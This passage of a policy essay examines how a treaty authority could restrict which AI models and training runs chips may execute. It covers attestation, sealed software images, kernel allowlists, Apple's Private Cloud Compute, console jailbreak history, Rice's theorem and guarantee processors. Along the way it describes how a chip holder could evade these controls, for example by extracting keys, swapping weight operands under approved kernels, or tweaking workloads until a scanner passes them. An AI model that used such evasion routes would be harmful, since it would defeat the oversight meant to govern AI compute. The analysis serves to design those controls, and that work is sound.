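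The authority could also require every registered chip to report and treat a missing report as a violation. It would need a complete register of chips and some power to inspect those that did not report. Gloria Z also points out that a report describes one deployment, so a data centre could show a valid report for one virtual machine while another ran a different model without monitoring. In the essay's rough example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and 1% of their capacity goes unreported. At 10^17 operations per second, the unreported capacity would reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days. The essay therefore also considers other checks, such as rerunning a sample of the declared work.

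### Keys in the hands of the chip's owner

All of these options require the attestation key to stay secret. A holder that extracted a chip's key could sign a report describing approved software while the chip ran something else. The authority could revoke that chip's certificate, but only after discovering the extraction.

Confidential computing offers some protection against physical interference. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model that includes an attacker who taps the connection to the GPU, replaces its firmware or removes it from the machine. They exclude an attacker who opens the chip's packaging to probe the circuits, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's own documents exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also count physical access among the hardware risks.

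These exclusions make sense for a cloud company, which can protect its machines with locked cages and cameras and would lose its customers if it attacked the machines itself. A state secretly breaking a treaty would have the chips in its own buildings, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that keys would survive an attack there unless chip makers hardened the chips first.

Nvidia's system depends on confidential virtual machines, and research published in 2025 and 2026 revealed security flaws in both Intel's and AMD's. Gu and colleagues write that such flaws require prompt firmware and microcode updates. The signed reports identify the versions in use, so an authority could refuse reports from machines without the updates. Updates can't fix everything, though, and Nvidia doesn't promise protection against an attacker with physical access. Gloria Z thinks most known weaknesses are fixable, given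 years of testing and more open hardware designs, but considers present systems too vulnerable for a treaty.

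## Extending approval from weights to the whole software stack

A hash of the weights does not restrict the code, so the authority could try approving the code as well. It could start by signing each kernel's hash, just as it signs each weight file's. This would do little to determine which model the chip runs, because most AI models use nearly the same kernels.

### What approved kernels can compute

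When the runtime launches a kernel, it tells the GPU where the code is and passes the kernel's arguments. For a matrix multiplication, these are the memory addresses of the two matrices, the address for the result and the sizes. The kernel's hash covers only the code. The kernel multiplies whatever is stored at those addresses, and it has to work this way because a language model uses it on hundreds of different matrices.

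Suppose the authority has approved four kernels. One multiplies two matrices, one adds two arrays, one multiplies an array by a single number, and one replaces negative numbers with zero. An approved model might compute A·r(Bx), where A and B are its weight matrices, x is the input, and r replaces negative numbers with zero. If the holder puts two other matrices, C and D, at the addresses of A and B, the chip computes C·r(Dx), a different model, even though every kernel still has a valid signature.

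The holder could also call the kernels more often to get a model with more layers. Mathematicians have proved that networks built from these few operations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, given enough weights. Language models also use other operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, but the kernels for these would be on the list too because approved models need them.

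Training needs little more. Take the matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which turns the input x = (1, 1) into (3, 7), and suppose the correct output was (2, 7). The error e is (3, 7) − (2, 7) = (1, 0), which the chip can find by multiplying the correct output by −1 and adding. The matrix kernel then multiplies e, written as a column, by x, written as a row. The result is a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which shows how strongly each weight contributes to the error. Training subtracts a small multiple of it:

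W_new = W − 0.1 · e xᵀ

The new matrix has rows (0.9, 1.9) and (3, 4), and it turns x into (2.8, 7), which is closer to the correct output. A real training run repeats this with far more weights and examples. If the model has several layers, the chip also has to pass the error backwards through them, which involves multiplying by each layer's transposed matrix. Standard matrix kernels usually have a transposition option.

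The authority could leave out kernels that only training uses, but there are few of them, and the holder could probably get the same results more slowly by combining other kernels.

### Binding code, order and operands

To approve a computation, the authority has to fix the kernels, the order in which they run, and the operands, meaning the data that each kernel works on. The approved model above has three steps:

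1. u = multiply(B, x)
2. v = replace(u)
3. y = multiply(A, v)

The kernels are "multiply" and "replace". For the operands, the authority would require that A and B have approved hashes, that x comes from the user, and that u and v are the results of the earlier steps.

If the authority approved the kernels and their order but not the operands, the holder could swap in C and D. This is a serious gap because many language models share an architecture and differ only in their weights. If it approved the kernels and the weights but not the order, the holder could skip step 2, add steps after step 3, or start further training from A and B. If it approved the order and the weights but not the kernels, the code called "multiply" might do something else.

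One signature could cover the whole software stack. The authority would list the steps, identify each kernel and weight matrix by its hash, and then hash the whole list. Changing a kernel, a weight or the order of the steps would change the final hash. An ONNX file is already fairly close to such a list, except that it doesn't fix the kernels.

Real software is more complicated than three steps. Prompts vary in length, so matrix sizes do too. A server runs the graph again for each new token until the answer is complete, and it saves some results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The authority would therefore have to approve a set of rules, such as a maximum size, a maximum number of repetitions and a place from which the runtime may read saved results. Each allowance gives the holder some freedom over what the chip computes. For example, if the runtime accepted saved results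 from another machine, the holder could supply numbers that no approved step had produced.

Signing a list of steps also doesn't make the chip follow it. The runtime has to check the list and launch the kernels accordingly, and the holder can replace the runtime unless the layers beneath it prevent this.

### Sealed images

A sealed image extends secure boot from the firmware to all the software above it, and the authority approves the image as a whole. The processor's permanent start-up code checks the firmware, the firmware checks the operating system, and the operating system loads only the listed driver and programs. Those programs contain the kernels, the graph and the hashes of the weights.

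| Layer | What it contributes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed boot | Only the approved firmware and operating system can start | The holder starts a different system that skips all the later checks |
| Signed driver | Only approved software can send commands to the GPU | A modified driver launches other kernels or changes their arguments |
| Fixed kernels | Each operation does what the reviewers saw | A kernel with a familiar name does something else |
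| Fixed graph | The approved order, with each operand from its approved source | Approved kernels run another model or a training step |
| Hashed weights | The approved numbers | The approved graph runs another model with the same architecture |
| No debugging | Nobody can pause the program and edit its memory | The holder replaces weights or intermediate results after the checks |
| No code supplied at run time | The reviewed kernels are the only kernels | The program loads a new kernel after it starts |

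The lower layers of software matter most, because a holder who controls the driver can send the GPU any kernel with any operands. A signature shows where a driver came from, but the driver may still have flaws. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's driver that could let an attacker take over the whole machine. The researchers confirmed it on several GPUs and driver versions. An authority would have had good reason to approve those drivers, since they were genuine.

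The authority would also need a way to retire an image with a known flaw. The chip could store a minimum version number that can only go up, and block any older image from starting. Phones and game consoles already do this with tiny fuses that the manufacturer's software burns permanently.

The accelerator also has to help enforce approval, because the holder could otherwise move the GPU to another computer. The guarantee processor that IFP proposes could reject commands from software it hadn't verified. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes using such a processor to make verifiable claims about what a chip will do as well as what it has done.

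A sealed image that met all these conditions would restrict computation far more than a hash of the weights would. The holder could still get a capable model to do many things by choosing its inputs, but couldn't load a different model or train a new one without defeating one of the layers.

### Kernels that don't exist yet

Much GPU software creates its kernels while it runs. PyTorch ordinarily calls kernels that its developers compiled in advance, but users can speed up a model with torch.compile, which records the model's operations and generates new kernels that combine several of them. For example, a single kernel can compute 2x + 1 for every number in an array and read the array from memory only once, whereas separate kernels for doubling and adding 1 would each read it.

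For Nvidia GPUs, torch.compile usually writes these kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language that OpenAI released in 2021. Triton compiles a kernel when the program first calls it, tailoring the result to details such as the number format. Programs written with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can also carry kernels in an intermediate form. The driver then translates them into machine code for the installed GPU, so a program can run on GPUs newer than the program.

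The authority can't sign the hash of a kernel that doesn't exist yet. The same model might also compile to different kernels on two machines with different GPUs or compiler versions.

For a finished model, the developer could compile everything in advance. Prompts vary in length, but the developer could pad each one to one of a few standard lengths. Doubling from 64 tokens up to 131,072 gives 12 lengths, so the image would need at most 12 versions of each kernel that depends on length. Padding would nearly double the size of a prompt just over one of these lengths, but the developer could reduce the wasted computation by adding more lengths.

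Researchers would find this much harder. Someone experimenting with new model designs may change the graph many times a day, and each change can produce new kernels. If the authority had to approve each one, the work would practically stop. That might suit a treaty meant to restrict AI research, but the requirement would also stop research on medical imaging or crop forecasts on the same chips.

Approving the compiler would not be enough, because a compiler translates whatever source code it receives. The sealed image could include an approved copy of Triton that signs each kernel it produces, and the chip could accept any kernel with that signature. But the signature would show only that the kernel came from the approved compiler. The authority would still need to approve the source code or find a way to judge unfamiliar code automatically.

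### How many kernels the authority would have to approve

Suppose a library of AI kernels has 50 operations. Each has 10 variants for different number types and matrix layouts, the library supports 4 generations of chips, and its developers release a new version every month. The number of compiled files in a year is

50 × 10 × 4 × 12 = 24,000.

At one hour per file, reviewing a hypothetical library of 24,000 files would take about 13 people a full year, working 1,800 hours each. At one day per file, it would take over 100 people, and few people have the right skills.

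The real number could be larger. When PyTorch's developers introduced version 2.0, they said PyTorch had more than 2,000 operators, including variants, and proposed reducing them to a core set of about 250. With 250 operations instead of 50, the same calculation gives 120,000 files a year. Other companies' chips would add more files.

The number of files to review could also be much smaller, because most kernels don't change between releases. If a tenth of them changed each month, the authority would review 2,000 files for the first release and 200 for each of the next 11, a total of 4,200. This saving depends on showing that the other files are the same. A new compiler version can change every compiled file even when the source code hasn't changed, so the authority would want to review the source once and then compile it independently to check that the results match.

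A sealed image also helps because the authority would need to review only the kernels in it, and a server for one language model probably uses a small fraction of the library. Many images would share kernels, so the authority could reuse its reviews. The number of images would then matter more than the number of kernels.

Slow approval would also be a problem, because operators want security flaws fixed within days. If approval took two months, every approved machine would run software with a publicly known flaw during that time, and some holders might welcome that. Hurrying would make the authority more likely to approve something it shouldn't. Certification bodies in other industries, such as aviation, face the same tradeoff, but aircraft software changes much less often than AI software.

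### People who write their own kernels

Companies and researchers write custom kernels because small improvements save a lot of money at scale. A well-known example is FlashAttention, which academic researchers published in 2022. It rearranges one of the slowest steps in a language model so that the GPU moves less data, and gives the same answer as the ordinary method. Under a strict allowlist, its inventors would have needed approval for every version they tried.

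Custom kernels can also be trade secrets. An AI company might reasonably hesitate to show its fastest code to an international authority whose staff come from rival countries. The authority could review such code on the company's premises or rely on a vetted outside auditor, but either would slow the review.

Weather forecasters, drug companies, engineers and film studios also run their own programs on GPUs, and many of these programs depend on matrix multiplication. If the authority exempted anything that its owner described as a simulation, the exemption would also cover the kernels used to run AI models. If it granted no exemption, it would have to review a huge amount of scientific code written by small groups who have never dealt with a regulator.

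The authority might give these users separate chips. Scientific work could run on unrestricted machines that inspectors visit or that are too small to run a large model, while the big AI clusters run sealed images. Chip makers could also build accelerators that support fewer kinds of program. These options would limit the damage to other fields, but each would replace some of the software restriction with a rule about who may have which chips.

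### Apple's sealed servers

Apple already runs something close to a sealed image. When a request needs a larger AI model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that use the company's own chips and a cut-down version of its phone and computer operating systems.

A server can run only code whose hash is in its trust cache, a list that Apple has signed for that server. A protected processor called the Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the server is running. The servers can't compile or load new code at run time. The model's files get the same protection against changes as the code. Apple also left out interactive debugging tools and remote shells, which let administrators type commands into a distant machine.

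This makes the servers harder to run. Engineers usually fix an outage by logging in to a server and inspecting it. Apple had to replace general-purpose logs with a limited set of measurements that it has specified and audited in advance. Apple did this to protect privacy, because an administrator who can inspect a server can also read users' requests. An authority would want the same restrictions to keep administrators from making the server do anything unapproved.

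Apple publishes the software for each release and records its measurements in a log that Apple can't secretly alter. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose measurements match the log. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple helps outsiders study the design, with a security guide, some source code and a simulated server, and pays them for reporting flaws. A treaty authority could borrow much of this approach to let every party examine the approved images.

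Even these servers have settings that change while they run. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, shows the security guide's contents list, which includes a chapter on properties Apple can configure at run time and files it distributes to the servers. The list also covers image generation, speech, video analysis and agents that use other tools. Sealing a software image therefore doesn't limit it to one function, and an authority would have to review all the allowed settings and functions.

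About two years after the launch, a researcher found a serious flaw. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, it could have let an attacker write files to a server with full privileges during start-up and send some technical data elsewhere. Apple paid the researcher $150,000 and, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), fixed the flaw in a later release. If the trust cache works as Apple describes, writing a file wouldn't by itself let the attacker run a new program. Still, the flaw shows that even a company with a lot of experience, full control of the hardware and a strong reason to get it right can miss something.

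In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. This is the closest existing example of a sealed image on the kind of chip an allowlist would cover. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company supplements confidential computing by applying its rules on inspection and administrator access to everything from the firmware to the application, and by keeping a permanent record of every machine in the fleet. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

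Using two vendors partly addresses the worry that one company could forge reports. This would be less reassuring in a treaty, because Apple, Google, Nvidia and Intel are all American companies.

The biggest difference from an allowlist is that Apple wants its servers to stay sealed. It controls the buildings, photographs the servers' components in high resolution before sealing them, and fits a tamper switch. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple also effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the system can prove to users. Apple could defeat its own restrictions, and under an allowlist the party in Apple's position would be under suspicion.

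### Phones and the Neural Engine

iPhones are a better comparison in one respect, because Apple sells them to people who may want to remove the restrictions. Since it opened the App Store in 2008, Apple has required apps to carry a valid signature. Hobbyists had already broken into the first iPhone within weeks of its release in 2007, and they found ways to run unsigned software on most versions of the system over the next decade. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple couldn't correct it in phones it had already sold.

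Apple's defences have improved a lot. On recent devices a separate, more protected component makes code-signing decisions, so an attacker who takes over the core of the operating system doesn't automatically control which programs may run. Public methods of removing the restrictions have become rare. But companies sell governments spyware that can take over current phones, so unpublished methods may still exist.

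According to Apple, some of its trust cache signatures work on any device, while others work on only one. An authority could approve an image in the second way, for a particular registered chip. It could then count the chips running each image, and withdraw permission from one holder by declining to sign the next version for that holder's chips.

The Apple Neural Engine, an accelerator inside Apple's phones and computers, is closer to a GPU. *Security and isolation*, a chapter in a guide to the engine based on reverse engineering, describes three checks on a program submitted to it. The driver verifies a signature over the compiled program, checks the model file against a trust cache, and prevents one app from attaching itself to another app's program. As part of the second check, the driver ties the data in memory to the file on disk so that nobody can substitute different data in between.

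On the older M1 chip, the engine's own firmware doesn't repeat any of this. It checks only the program's structure, such as whether its parts overlap in memory, and relies on the driver for the rest, so the engine would be no more secure than the driver. On the newer M5, programs run inside an isolated component that the operating system's core can reach only through a narrow channel. An allowlist would need to move toward this kind of isolation, because a holder who controls the main computer would try to remove a check in the driver.

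The Neural Engine's signatures don't limit which models people use. App developers can run their own models on the engine through Core ML, Apple's machine learning toolkit, and Apple's software compiles them into the form the engine accepts. As with an approved compiler, a valid signature on the result shows that the program went through Apple's process, not that anyone at Apple judged the model.

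### Game consoles

Console makers have tried for decades to stop owners from running unapproved software, mainly to prevent piracy. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, ran only programs that Sony had signed, apart from an official option to install Linux. In late 2010, hackers showed that Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures, which let them work out the private key that anyone could then use to sign programs. Some of the hackers thought the console had resisted hacking for so long partly because the Linux option had satisfied skilled hobbyists until Sony withdrew it earlier that year.

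The Nintendo Switch, which uses an Nvidia processor, went on sale in March 2017. Thirteen months later, researchers published a flaw in the processor's permanent start-up code. Nintendo fixed the flaw in new consoles but couldn't repair those already sold.

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, did much better, and for about a decade nobody published a way to run unapproved games on it. Microsoft also sold a cheap developer mode that let owners run their own programs within limits. An authority could likewise give scientists an easy legal way to run their own programs, so that fewer people would have a motive to attack its chips. But a developer mode for a GPU would have to accept new kernels, which the sealed image is meant to prevent.

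A restriction that lasts a few years can be good enough for a console, because many games sell mostly in their first months. It might also be useful on AI chips, which data centres often replace after about five years. If the restriction is broken, a console maker can still ban modified consoles from its online services, which most owners want, but a government with its own cluster needs nothing further from the chip maker to keep running a model.

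### Do these precedents show that it can work?

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the optimistic case. It notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features needed to govern AI through hardware. Its examples include the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres, and the security chips that some video games use to prevent cheating. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

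CNAS mostly considers simpler restrictions, such as a licence that a chip must renew to keep working. The iPhone is a closer precedent for a sealed image than for a licence, because it restricts which software may run. The estimate covers hardware security, so it leaves out the time to review kernels and the change in how programmers work if chips stop accepting kernels compiled at run time.

Rohlf (2024) doubts that the comparison with phones holds. He accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave has largely withstood attacks in recent years. But breaking an export control is worth far more to a government than unlocking a phone, so he expects a government to spend far more on it. It could extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, or steal the source code from its developers. He thinks the designers should assume that an adversary will find and use any flaw.

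CNAS agrees that the technology needs strengthening before anyone relies on it against such adversaries, and its later working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), repeats the point. The disagreement is about whether strengthening can be enough.

One of CNAS's replies is to force updates. A hardened security module would block the chip unless its firmware was current, so the holder would have to install the patch for any newly found flaw. This works well for flaws that become public before the holder has used them. But a holder who has already used a flaw to disable the module has also disabled the requirement to update, and a government that finds a flaw will keep it secret. Rohlf makes the related point that patches are harder to deliver when an adversary has the device.

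CNAS also proposes tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections, which would detect attacks instead of preventing them. These measures are most useful against physical attacks. A holder who exploits a software bug may leave no visible sign on the chip, so inspectors would also have to check what the chip was running.

Rohlf's more useful contribution is to judge designs by how the effort of an attack grows with the number of chips. A software mistake shared by every chip takes a lot of work to find, but almost none to exploit after that. If each chip has a unique key that an attacker can extract only with special equipment, the effort rises with every chip.

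An attack that must be repeated on every chip can cost much more than one that works on all of them. The H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, based on the price of 16 of them in MIRI's draft treaty. In a hypothetical case, a government with 10,000 H100s spends $20 million to find a flaw that works on all of them, which adds $2,000, or about 6%, to the cost of each. If it instead had to spend $20,000 in a laboratory on every chip, the attack would cost $200 million and add about 64% to the cost of each. That increase might persuade a government to buy or build other chips, but it probably wouldn't stop one that badly wanted the computing power.

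A sealed image is vulnerable by this test because everyone runs the same software. The fewer images the authority approves, the more carefully it can review each one, but a flaw in any of them would then affect more chips. Separate keys for each chip don't help if the shared software has a mistake that lets the holder take control after start-up. Smaller software would have fewer mistakes, and Apple takes this approach by removing components its servers don't need. Nvidia's drivers are large because they support many chips and many kinds of program, so making them small enough to review thoroughly would mean dropping support for some of them.

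Rohlf adds that restrictions on some chips achieve nothing if the adversary can get others. China, the target of the American export controls he discusses, was already investing heavily in its own chip industry. The console makers could ignore this problem because pirated copies of their games wouldn't run on a rival's machine, but a model whose weights are available will run on almost any accelerator with enough memory.

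## Deciding what an unfamiliar program computes

A sealed image restricts a chip by blocking all new code, which would end a lot of legitimate work on GPUs. A more convenient chip would accept unapproved code and check it automatically. Ideally, it would determine what any program computes and block those that compute a forbidden model. Mathematicians have known since 1953 that no such check can be right about every program. More limited checks are possible, and researchers have designed several and built a few.

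### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program outputs, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no automatic procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property. One such property is giving the same outputs as model M. A computer can easily check whether a program contains more than 1,000 lines of code, because that depends only on how the program is written.

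The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always answer it. Then a programmer could write a program D that takes a program P as input and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own code. D runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. If D receives its own code, it must therefore run forever if it stops, and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist. The essential argument goes back to a paper Alan Turing published in 1936.

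A perfect model detector would amount to the same impossible program. Suppose a detector C always recognises programs that compute a forbidden model M. To find out whether some program P stops on an input i, write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run P on i and ignore the result.
2. Compute M on whatever the user has typed.

If P stops, Q reaches step 2 and produces M's outputs, so C flags it. If P never stops, Q never reaches step 2 and outputs nothing, so C does not flag it. C's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no program can determine for every P. The same construction works for other properties of a program's outputs.

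The theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. On a real chip, a checker could in principle follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory hold 640 billion bits, which allows 2^640,000,000,000 states, far too many for this method to work in practice.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers it unclear how much such limits matter for accelerators. AI workloads consist mostly of regular arithmetic on large matrices, and nobody has an ordinary reason to write a program like Q. But the authority can't count on judging only typical programs, because under an allowlist the holder chooses the program and may want it to be hard to judge.

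### What a checker can still decide

A program that performs a fixed list of operations, with no loops that depend on its data, always stops, and a checker can read the list to calculate how much work the program will do before it runs. For example, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, whatever numbers are in them. But questions about the output may still take too long to answer. To learn whether any 64-bit input produces a certain result, a checker might have to try all 2^64 inputs, about 18 billion billion.

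Logs of finished work are also easier to judge than programs. It isn't always possible to predict how many times a loop will repeat, but the log might show afterward that it repeated 37 times. However, the chip has already done the work by the time anyone judges the log.

Another option is to reject any program the checker can't verify. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that never accepts a bad program and sometimes rejects a good one. A checker that rejects everything meets that standard, but a useful one has to accept most of the code people write, and only experiments can show how close it comes.

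Defining what to look for may be harder than any of this. If the authority forbids model M and somebody trains M a little further so that one answer in a hundred changes, the new program no longer computes M, and even a perfect detector for M would miss it. The number of training operations and the size of a model are much easier to define than "a dangerous model", but they are only rough guides to what a model can do.

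### A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure

The most detailed plan for judging workloads on the chip comes from a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an accelerator and a small guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read some of the accelerator's internal state. The guarantee processor can sign a statement about the work, such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train", without revealing the model. It can also block the accelerator to enforce a rule.

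The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states could set them jointly. If a group set them, the processor would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. Like CNAS, Petrie and colleagues also suggest forcing updates, perhaps every three months.

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, which makes it easier for rival governments to inspect. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, so it would need only about half a percent of the GPU's computing power. They would start with the network card, which connects the accelerator to other machines. An outside team could replace this card without redesigning the GPU.

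A network card receives only part of the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory but only about 128 gigabytes a second over its connection to the wider network. The card can also read the accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated holder might falsify those readings. It would be harder to falsify the readings of a guarantee processor on the accelerator chip itself. They estimate that chips designed this way would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

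The enclosure protects both processors from the holder. One design embeds a mesh of fine conductors in the walls and measures its electrical resistance, which changes if somebody cuts through it. To enforce an allowlist, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator after detecting a cut and before the holder could remove the guarantee processor, for example by discharging capacitors through the accelerator's circuits. It would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

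Petrie and Aarne think the best existing enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that a national government could probably do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the plan is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to settle for weaker security and simpler rules.

A secure guarantee processor would still need a way to judge what a program computes. Petrie and Aarne consider four methods: audited logs, automatic scanning, declared compute graphs and a restricted programming framework.

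### Logs and audits

The guarantee processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their hashes. Later, the developer gives an auditor complete snapshots that match the hashes, along with code and data to explain how the memory changed from one snapshot to the next. The auditor decides whether the code and data account for the changes and whether the work was allowed.

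Of the four methods, this could show most directly which model ran, because the auditor can see the weights and read the code. Petrie and Aarne admit that it exposes sensitive information and could take skilled engineers a lot of time, particularly if a developer has disguised forbidden work. The logs could stay on the premises unless there was an incident, or the auditor could receive them after a delay, when the developer's methods were no longer secret.

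### Automatic scanning

A scanner would measure how many clock cycles ordinary, unmodified workloads use, how much power they draw, how many accelerators take part, and how data moves between chips and through memory. The rules might also require the developer to hand over the kernels. A classifier would compare the scanner's readings with known patterns and label the work compliant or non-compliant. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could do part of this by reading the kernel logs, so the developer's information would never leave the building.

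They accept that such a scanner would block some harmless jobs and pass some forbidden ones. A developer whose harmless job was blocked might not want to reveal it to prove the mistake, although a simpler harmless example that triggered the same mistake might be enough. A more serious problem is that a holder willing to break the rules openly could keep altering a forbidden workload until the scanner passed it.

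Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but it would be difficult to hide from a government, and treaty parties who want to inspect the mechanism may not accept the secrecy. The authority could also save readings and rescan them with each improved classifier. That might deter a holder who fears discovery, but not one who had already left the agreement.

### Declared compute graphs

The developer could instead declare the compute graph, and the guarantee processor would check whether the declaration is true. The declaration would list simple operations on blocks of data, such as "multiply these two matrices and store the result here" or "send this block to that chip". A program can check this list much more easily than it can interpret arbitrary code.

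With a static declaration, the developer submits the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor tests the graph against the rules and refuses the job if the graph fails. Otherwise, it checks that the accelerator performs what the graph describes. With a dynamic declaration, the developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor checks each declaration, adds it to a log and periodically tests the log against the rules. Either method could produce a signed certificate that the work complied with the rules.

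The guarantee processor could check a claim by inspecting the kernels sent to the accelerator, if the accelerator can be trusted to follow them. Otherwise, it could recompute a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could leave gaps and that hidden state inside the accelerator could affect a result without appearing in the graph.

Static declarations work for a job whose steps are known in advance, such as running an ordinary language model a fixed number of times. They fail for a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers each contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of the experts. The operations therefore depend on the text, which doesn't exist when the developer submits the graph.

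Suppose each layer has eight experts and the router chooses two. There are 28 possible pairs, so a model with 60 such layers has 28^60, or about 10^87, possible routes for one token. The developer could avoid having multiple routes by running every expert every time and discarding the results from those the router didn't choose, but this would be very wasteful. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that Petrie and Aarne discuss, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so running every expert would use about 18 times as many weights. The authority could also approve a graph with a choice inside it, but then it would have to reason about every combination of choices.

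Dynamic declarations handle this easily because the log records which experts processed each token. They also avoid the problem that Rice's theorem creates for loops, since the log contains only operations that took place. But the authority can no longer refuse a whole job in advance. A forbidden computation could run until the next check, which may be long enough if the holder wants only a short answer.

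### How much a log of operations would hold

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process 10 kernels a second and that describing each would take about one kilobyte. One chip would then produce 10 kilobytes of log a second, which is easy to store. A job on 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 × 10 KB/s = 1 GB/s,

and a job on a million chips would produce 10 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne's concern is that each guarantee processor might need the whole graph to judge a job shared between many chips, and a copy of the log on every device would soon fill its storage. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s for 54 days. At the same rate, the complete log of that run would come to about 750 terabytes.

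Ten kernels a second may also be too low. A server that ran an 80-layer model 20 times a second, with five kernels per layer, would launch 8,000 kernels and produce 8 megabytes of log each second. But the server would repeat nearly the same steps each time, so compression could probably make the log much smaller. Somebody would need to measure real workloads to settle this.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors divide up the analysis or keep only a summary. They work out one summary in detail, a count of the arithmetic operations that contributed to a result. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would then count its own 2,000 operations twice and get 5,000. The guarantee processors therefore keep a separate count for every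 chip and attach the list of counts to all the data they send. A's list would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

A holder could hide earlier work by feeding the results of one training run into another as ordinary input. An auditor could check where outside data came from, or the guarantee processor could delay it for a long time. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the chips stop after 10^26 operations and outside data has to wait three months, so a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting from saved results.

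This scheme could enforce a limit on the size of a training run without anyone understanding the model. An allowlist would also require the log to identify the weights. If the log included a hash of each block of weights, the guarantee processor could compare the hashes with the approved list. Unlike a check made only when the file loads, this would show that the chip used those weights. The processor would still have to tell weights from inputs, which the accelerator processes the same way.

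Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus mainly on dynamic logging. They estimate that creating the language for describing workloads and the system for checking it would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate existing kernels would take about four more. Classifiers that recognise activities such as training in the log would take further work, including more than 10 person-years to explore the more sophisticated guarantees. They put the cost of the whole third-party programme, including an enclosure and a processor, at $10 million to $100 million.

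### A restricted programming framework

The hardware could accept work only through an approved framework, a set of functions that developers call instead of writing their own kernels. The developer writes a program using these functions and supplies details such as the number and size of the layers. The framework checks the details and launches the operations itself. If the framework had no function for loops that depend on data, nobody could submit a program that contained one.

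This is the closest of the four to a sealed image, since it limits what people can write. It also avoids mistaken refusals, because any program the framework can express is allowed. Petrie and Aarne's main reservation is that developers would have to change how they work. Adapting a popular framework such as PyTorch would reduce the disruption, but such a framework wasn't designed to resist attack and might contain flaws that let people bypass the restriction.

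The framework could control the number of layers but not which weights they use, so the authority would still need to check the weights.

### Proving which memory a kernel can touch

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a system that checks a narrower question about unfamiliar GPU code, whether a kernel stays within its own areas of memory, so that several customers who distrust each other can safely share one GPU. It examines each kernel before running it and accepts only those it can prove stay within bounds. It reads the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or see the source.

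Suppose a kernel fills an array with a single value. The program launches it as 128 blocks of 256 threads, which are copies of the kernel that run in parallel. Each thread works out its own number,

n = 256 × block + thread,

and writes four bytes at the address base + 4n. The block number is at most 127 and the thread number within a block is at most 255, so n is at most 256 × 127 + 255 = 32,767. The kernel can therefore write only to the 131,072 bytes that begin at the base address. If all of those bytes belong to the customer, the kernel is safe on every possible run. The address and the number of blocks depend on the launch, so the system writes down the limits it has assumed and checks the actual values each time.

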